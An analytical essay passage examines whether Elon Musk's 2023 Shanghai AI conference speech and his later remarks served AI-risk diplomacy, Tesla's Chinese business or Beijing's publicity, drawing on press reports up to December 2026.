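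Two days before the summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside each lab, limiting the pace of progress by agreement among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking a global agreement. Musk responded, "Dario is right." Early coverage, such as *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), took this as support for a slowdown. Musk later clarified that he agreed with Amodei about the seriousness of the risk but did not accept the whole plan, according to *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (The Paper, 2026). Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, complained that the statement had required no sacrifice from Musk and that he did not defend the idea after President Trump rejected it, though if the clarification is accurate, Musk had never fully adopted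 it.

Amodei wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that the case for slowing down was now strong. Musk had by then moved in the opposite direction. He had supported a pause in 2023 but held back from a slowdown when the models were far more capable.

Simple self-interest does not quite explain this. If Musk signed in 2023 because he was behind and wanted time to catch up, he had a similar motive in September 2026. On 24 September he predicted that SpaceX would match the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in two to three months and could lead the field within six, according to Forbes Italia's *Musk sfida OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026). But by then he had more to lose. A slowdown might have restricted his own lab, which had no model to pause in March 2023. It could also have hurt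 SpaceX's computing rental business. Anthropic alone had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceX, according to company filings described in IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

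## Whether the speech served AI safety, Tesla or Beijing

Musk said he wanted to draw China into international regulation of AI. Other observers pointed to Tesla's dependence on Shanghai, or to what Beijing gained when a famous American praised Chinese AI at a state event while Washington tightened its controls. One speech can serve all three purposes. The readings differ over facts that outsiders can partly check, such as whether Chinese rules changed after Musk spoke to officials and how soon Tesla got approval for its driving software.

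### Musk's case for engagement

Musk visited China from 30 May to 1 June 2023 and posted almost nothing about it. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk's quiet, untweeted China trip* pieced the visit together from official statements and sightings on Chinese social media. In 44 hours he met the foreign minister, Qin Gang, two other ministers and, on his last morning, Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai. Reuters reported that he also met Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, the sixth-ranking official in the Communist Party, but neither side announced that meeting at the time.

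A few days later Musk told Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then a presidential candidate, in a live Twitter conversation that he had discussed AI with China's leaders. He said he had warned them that a superintelligence built in China would threaten the government's sovereignty. He gave a fuller account on 12 July, six days after the Shanghai speech, in a Twitter conversation with two members of Congress, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, and Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican.

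In *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*, Butts reports that Musk argued the biggest obstacle to regulating AI outside China was the worry that Beijing would stay out and gain an advantage. Musk thought Beijing would join, because "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence." He called China "definitely interested" in a cooperative international framework.

This argument relies on the Party's wish to stay in power, so it does not require trust in the Party's goodwill. But a government that fears a superintelligence would not necessarily sign a treaty. It might instead regulate only at home, or hurry to build a system that it controls.

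The only evidence that Musk gave this warning is his own word. MIT Technology Review's account of the meetings does not mention AI, and the industry ministry said he and its minister discussed electric and connected cars. This doesn't refute him, because official summaries are short and a Chinese ministry would be very unlikely to publish a warning that AI could topple the Party.

Little of this argument appears in the quotations from the Shanghai speech, which include neither the point about sovereignty nor a call for an international framework. If Musk was engaging Beijing on AI risk, he did so mostly in private.

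### Gallagher's doubts

Gallagher chaired the House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. On 12 July he objected to Musk's claims about Beijing, and the reports of the conversation do not show him discussing the speech. In the most detailed account, NTD reported his fear that the Party would use AI to "perfect a technical totalitarian surveillance state." Musk replied with the argument about superintelligence.

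That reply missed the point, because surveillance needs only cameras, face recognition and software that sifts large amounts of data, all of which China already had. Its government could restrain superintelligence and keep expanding surveillance.

Gallagher also said he was "very skeptical" that the Party could be constructive in any international framework on AI, and asked Musk to name another framework where it had been. Musk answered that he was "kind of pro-China." He admitted to having "some vested interests" in China but said he honestly thought the country was underrated and that its people wanted the same things as Americans. He mentioned China's progress in electric cars and in solar and wind power, and conceded very significant disagreements, above all over Taiwan.

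None of these is an international framework. Musk could have cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. China joined it and phased out most of the chemicals it bans. After scientists traced new emissions of one banned gas to eastern China in the late 2010s, the emissions fell again. The example only partly supports Musk, because monitoring stations abroad could detect that gas in the air, and nobody has an equally simple way to detect a secret training run.

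The two congressmen also disagreed about how to regulate AI in the United States. Khanna wanted an AI agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Gallagher thought a sensible law might be out of date very quickly and wanted a more flexible process.

### Whether Musk influenced Chinese rules

Musk told the congressmen that his warning "did resonate" and that Chinese leaders were now taking action on regulation. Beijing had started work on AI regulation before his trip. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, seven weeks before he arrived. It published the final version on 13 July, a week after the Shanghai speech and a day after his conversation with the congressmen.

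The content of the rules is also evidence against Musk's influence. They deal mainly with what chatbots and image generators may produce, where their training data comes from and how companies label the output, and contain no measures against a superintelligence. The regulator also loosened the rules between April and July by exempting systems that developers do not offer to the public, whereas Musk's warning would have been a reason to tighten supervision of research. A Reuters report on TechCentral described the final rules as paving the way for Chinese companies to launch AI services.

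He may still have made senior officials take the long-term danger more seriously, although the idea was not new to them. In September 2021, a committee under the science ministry had published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times.

### Cooperation on Beijing's terms

Musk's claim that Beijing was interested in an international framework has better support. When a reporter asked about Musk's remarks on 13 July 2023, foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said China was willing to promote "an international mechanism with universal participation," TechCentral reported.

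In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative called on developers to keep AI under human control and supported a new international institution under the United Nations. It also opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures," the usual Chinese term for sanctions such as the American chip controls. Two weeks later, at the British summit, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which, like the initiative, was not binding.

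Xi returned to the subject in July 2026, when he became the first Chinese president to address WAIC in person. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure AI is always under human control" (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). The rest of the speech was more about power between countries. Xi said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and objected to "overstretching" the idea of national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, read this as a criticism of US policy. The speech's title referred to a "just and equitable" system of governance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*).

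The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Besides 12 Asian and 10 African countries, Vaid listed Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The list included neither the United States nor any large Western European country. Without the United States, the organization cannot supervise most of the leading developers, so it is not the framework Musk described in 2023.

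Beijing has also been willing to talk to Washington directly. The two governments held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later their leaders agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University.

Musk was therefore right that China would take part in international discussions. Gallagher doubted that it would take the harder step of accepting limits that put it at some disadvantage and letting others check that it kept them. No agreement China has signed so far tests whether it would.

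### Tesla's interests in China

One argument for a business motive is that Tesla depended on its Shanghai factory, which built more than half of the cars the company sold worldwide in 2022. China was also Tesla's second-largest market, after the United States. Tesla could not easily have moved production elsewhere. *Elon Musk's Chinese odyssey* (Zhang, 2023) explained that Shanghai's government had given the factory special support on condition that at least 90 percent of the parts in cars sold in China were Chinese-made. The share passed 95 percent in 2022. During the strict lockdown that year, the city made extra arrangements so that Tesla could resume production.

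The same city government runs WAIC, so Musk was a guest of officials who had helped his most important factory and could still help or hinder it. Later in July 2023, the South China Morning Post's *Global Impact* newsletter said his appearance was perhaps unsurprising given his "immense business interests in China."

Vivek Ramaswamy made a related charge about Musk's May visit. According to Fox Business, he wrote on Twitter that it was "deeply concerning" that Musk had met the foreign ministry to oppose decoupling and had called the United States and China "conjoined twins." The phrase comes from the ministry's summary of the meeting. Ramaswamy added that a Tesla vice president had reposted the statement on Chinese social media but not in the United States, implying that the company was tailoring its message to each country. Musk's conduct in July doesn't fit that charge well, since he publicly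 told a hawkish Republican that he was "kind of pro-China."

Tesla also wanted permission to sell its driver-assistance software in China. Zhang thought Musk had probably discussed it on the May trip. If the speech was meant to earn that permission, it worked very slowly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Musk makes a surprise trip to China, reportedly to lobby for approval |
| February 2025 | Tesla launches a less advanced version, but the rollout soon stops pending approval |
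| August 2026 | Tesla denies rumors that it is giving up on the software in China |
| 3 December 2026 | Musk tells shareholders that approval will probably come that month |
| 4 December 2026 | Tesla announces an upgrade that can handle city streets under driver supervision |

The 2024 trip achieved less than it first seemed to. Just after Musk met officials, an industry association announced that two Tesla models complied with China's data-security rules, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported tentative approval for the software. But the Chinese carmakers BYD, Nio and Li Auto passed the same data test (Lim, 2024, *Why Tesla's Elon Musk is lobbying Beijing to approve its self-driving car*), so the clearance was not a special favor. By August 2026, Tesla's list of 12 markets for the software still did not include China (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla denies rumors it's abandoning 'Full Self-Driving'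 push in China*).

AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026), a Reuters report, called the December upgrade a meaningful breakthrough. Chinese owners who had paid about $8,000 for the package could previously use it only on highways. Tesla expects the upgrade to reach all eligible cars within two to six weeks, but cars built before 2023 do not qualify. It is unclear whether this is the full approval that Musk had told shareholders to expect.

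The delay hurt Tesla. While it waited, BYD and brands that work with Huawei released their own software for city driving. Tesla's sales in China fell 15 percent in the first ten months of 2026, when total electric-car sales there fell 4.7 percent.

The upgrade came almost three and a half years after the speech, which is far too long a gap to treat it as a reward. If personal diplomacy mattered at all, Musk's more recent contacts are more likely to have helped. *追上特朗普专机，马斯克又来了* (中国新闻周刊, 2026) reports that he flew to Beijing with President Trump in May 2026, sat at the main table at the White House dinner for Xi in September and joined Trump in Shenzhen on 18 November. Tesla announced the upgrade 16 days later.

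The failure to win quick approval doesn't show that Musk had no business motive, because people often flatter officials and get nothing for it. He may also have wanted only to protect what Tesla already had. If so, success would have left Tesla's position unchanged, which makes this explanation very hard to test.

### The gain for Beijing

Zhang saw the May visit as "soft diplomacy," in which a government uses business, sport or culture to improve relations when official ties are bad. She compared it to the American table tennis team's trip to China in 1971, which came before President Nixon's. Welcoming Musk let Beijing show it was still open to foreign investment and distinguished American companies from their government. Zhang approved and hoped it would build trust. Her essay appeared a month before the speech, but the same reasoning applies to inviting Musk to WAIC.

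Musk's presence mattered more to the conference in 2023 than it would have a few years earlier. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business had all sponsored it in 2019, according to the *South China Morning Post* newsletter, while Qualcomm was the only foreign sponsor in 2023. The newsletter said the event "at least had one big foreign public figure who could make headlines."

Critics have since made a broader charge about the conference. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records a question by the state broadcaster CCTV about claims that China was using WAIC to win support from developing countries and gain dominance in AI. CCTV is a friendly outlet, and it named only *The Economist*, which had called China's open-source AI a trap. The charge fits the 2023 conference less well than the 2026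 one, which had a keynote by Xi and a new organization to promote.

Several Chinese newspapers left out Musk's praise in 2023, whereas a planned publicity campaign would have put it first. Beijing did benefit, but mainly because he appeared at all. He could have given a much sterner speech about AI risk and still provided that benefit.

### What Musk says about Chinese AI now

Musk has become more emphatic about Chinese AI since he praised it in 2023. If he had only wanted to please his hosts then, he might have dropped the subject in front of Americans. In mid-2026 he forecast that China would probably match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then a leading American model, in the first quarter of 2027, Tom's Hardware reported. In August he called China the strongest competitor to his own AI company, according to IT之家.

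On 29 September he said at a White House event that the United States led in software but that China was its biggest competitor and generated about three times as much electricity. 凤凰网's *马斯克：AI真正的挑战是电力，中国发电量大约是美国的3倍* (2026) reported that he was answering a question about how America could stay ahead. This answer also served his interests, since he was asking for more power generation and his company runs large data centers. But he has now told several different audiences that China is strong in AI, which makes it likely that he believes it.

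Li Cheng, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, told 中国新闻周刊 that Musk had moved during 2026 from seeing a slight American lead to accepting that China was overtaking the United States in many areas of AI. That is Li's interpretation, though the White House remark shows Musk still saw an American lead in software.

Some Chinese coverage linked Musk to the view that China's strength in AI could endanger American security. In a question to the foreign ministry, reported by 中国新闻网 on 14 September 2026, a Reuters journalist attributed both this view and a call to slow AI development to "Musk and others". The report's headline, *中方回应马斯克涉华言论* (2026), translates as "China responds to Musk's remarks about China".

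Musk does not appear to have made the argument about national security. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) said three executives had called for a slowdown but credited that argument to Amodei alone. Xinhua's Chinese report on the same briefing did the same. Musk responded to Amodei's essay with only three words of agreement, Yahoo News reported, and he later distanced himself from parts of it. The question printed by 中国新闻网 probably combined the executives' views.

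Musk's cross-testing proposal that month suggested the opposite, because it would require considerable trust between American and Chinese companies. Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, reported that experts thought a sweeping agreement was unlikely when Trump and Xi met later in September. The proposal is better evidence for the engagement reading than anything the press quoted from Shanghai, because Musk explicitly asked for Chinese participation while in the United States.

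He has also continued to praise China. In Shenzhen on 19 November he said, "I am a huge fan of China," according to Xinhua's *You can't understand China unless you visit* (2026). 第一财经 reported in *马斯克"深圳行"连线两场峰会* (2026) that he told an American conference by video he had come partly to visit the Shanghai factory and thank its staff.

### Records that would separate the readings

Notes from Musk's May 2023 meetings would help most, especially the one with Ding Xuexiang. They would show whether Musk raised superintelligence, how long he spent on it and whether anyone on the Chinese side followed it up. They would also show whether he asked for approval of Tesla's software in the same conversation. If he did, officials may have heard the warning about AI as a courtesy before the real request.

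How the invitation came about matters almost as much. Musk met Shanghai's Party secretary on 1 June and spoke at the city's conference five weeks later, so the two men could have arranged the speech then. But Musk had also taken part in 2019 and 2020, so the organizers may just have asked him again. Letters between them and Tesla would show who proposed the speech and whether they discussed it alongside the company's business with the city. Drafts would show whether the hosts asked for his praise of China or for a softer warning about AI.

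The regulators' files on Tesla's software could explain the long wait for approval. A dispute over data or safety would suggest that Musk's standing with Chinese leaders made little difference. If senior officials delayed the approval and then granted it around the 2026 summits, his access to them would seem to have mattered much more, though that would still be weak evidence of what an eight-minute video achieved in 2023.
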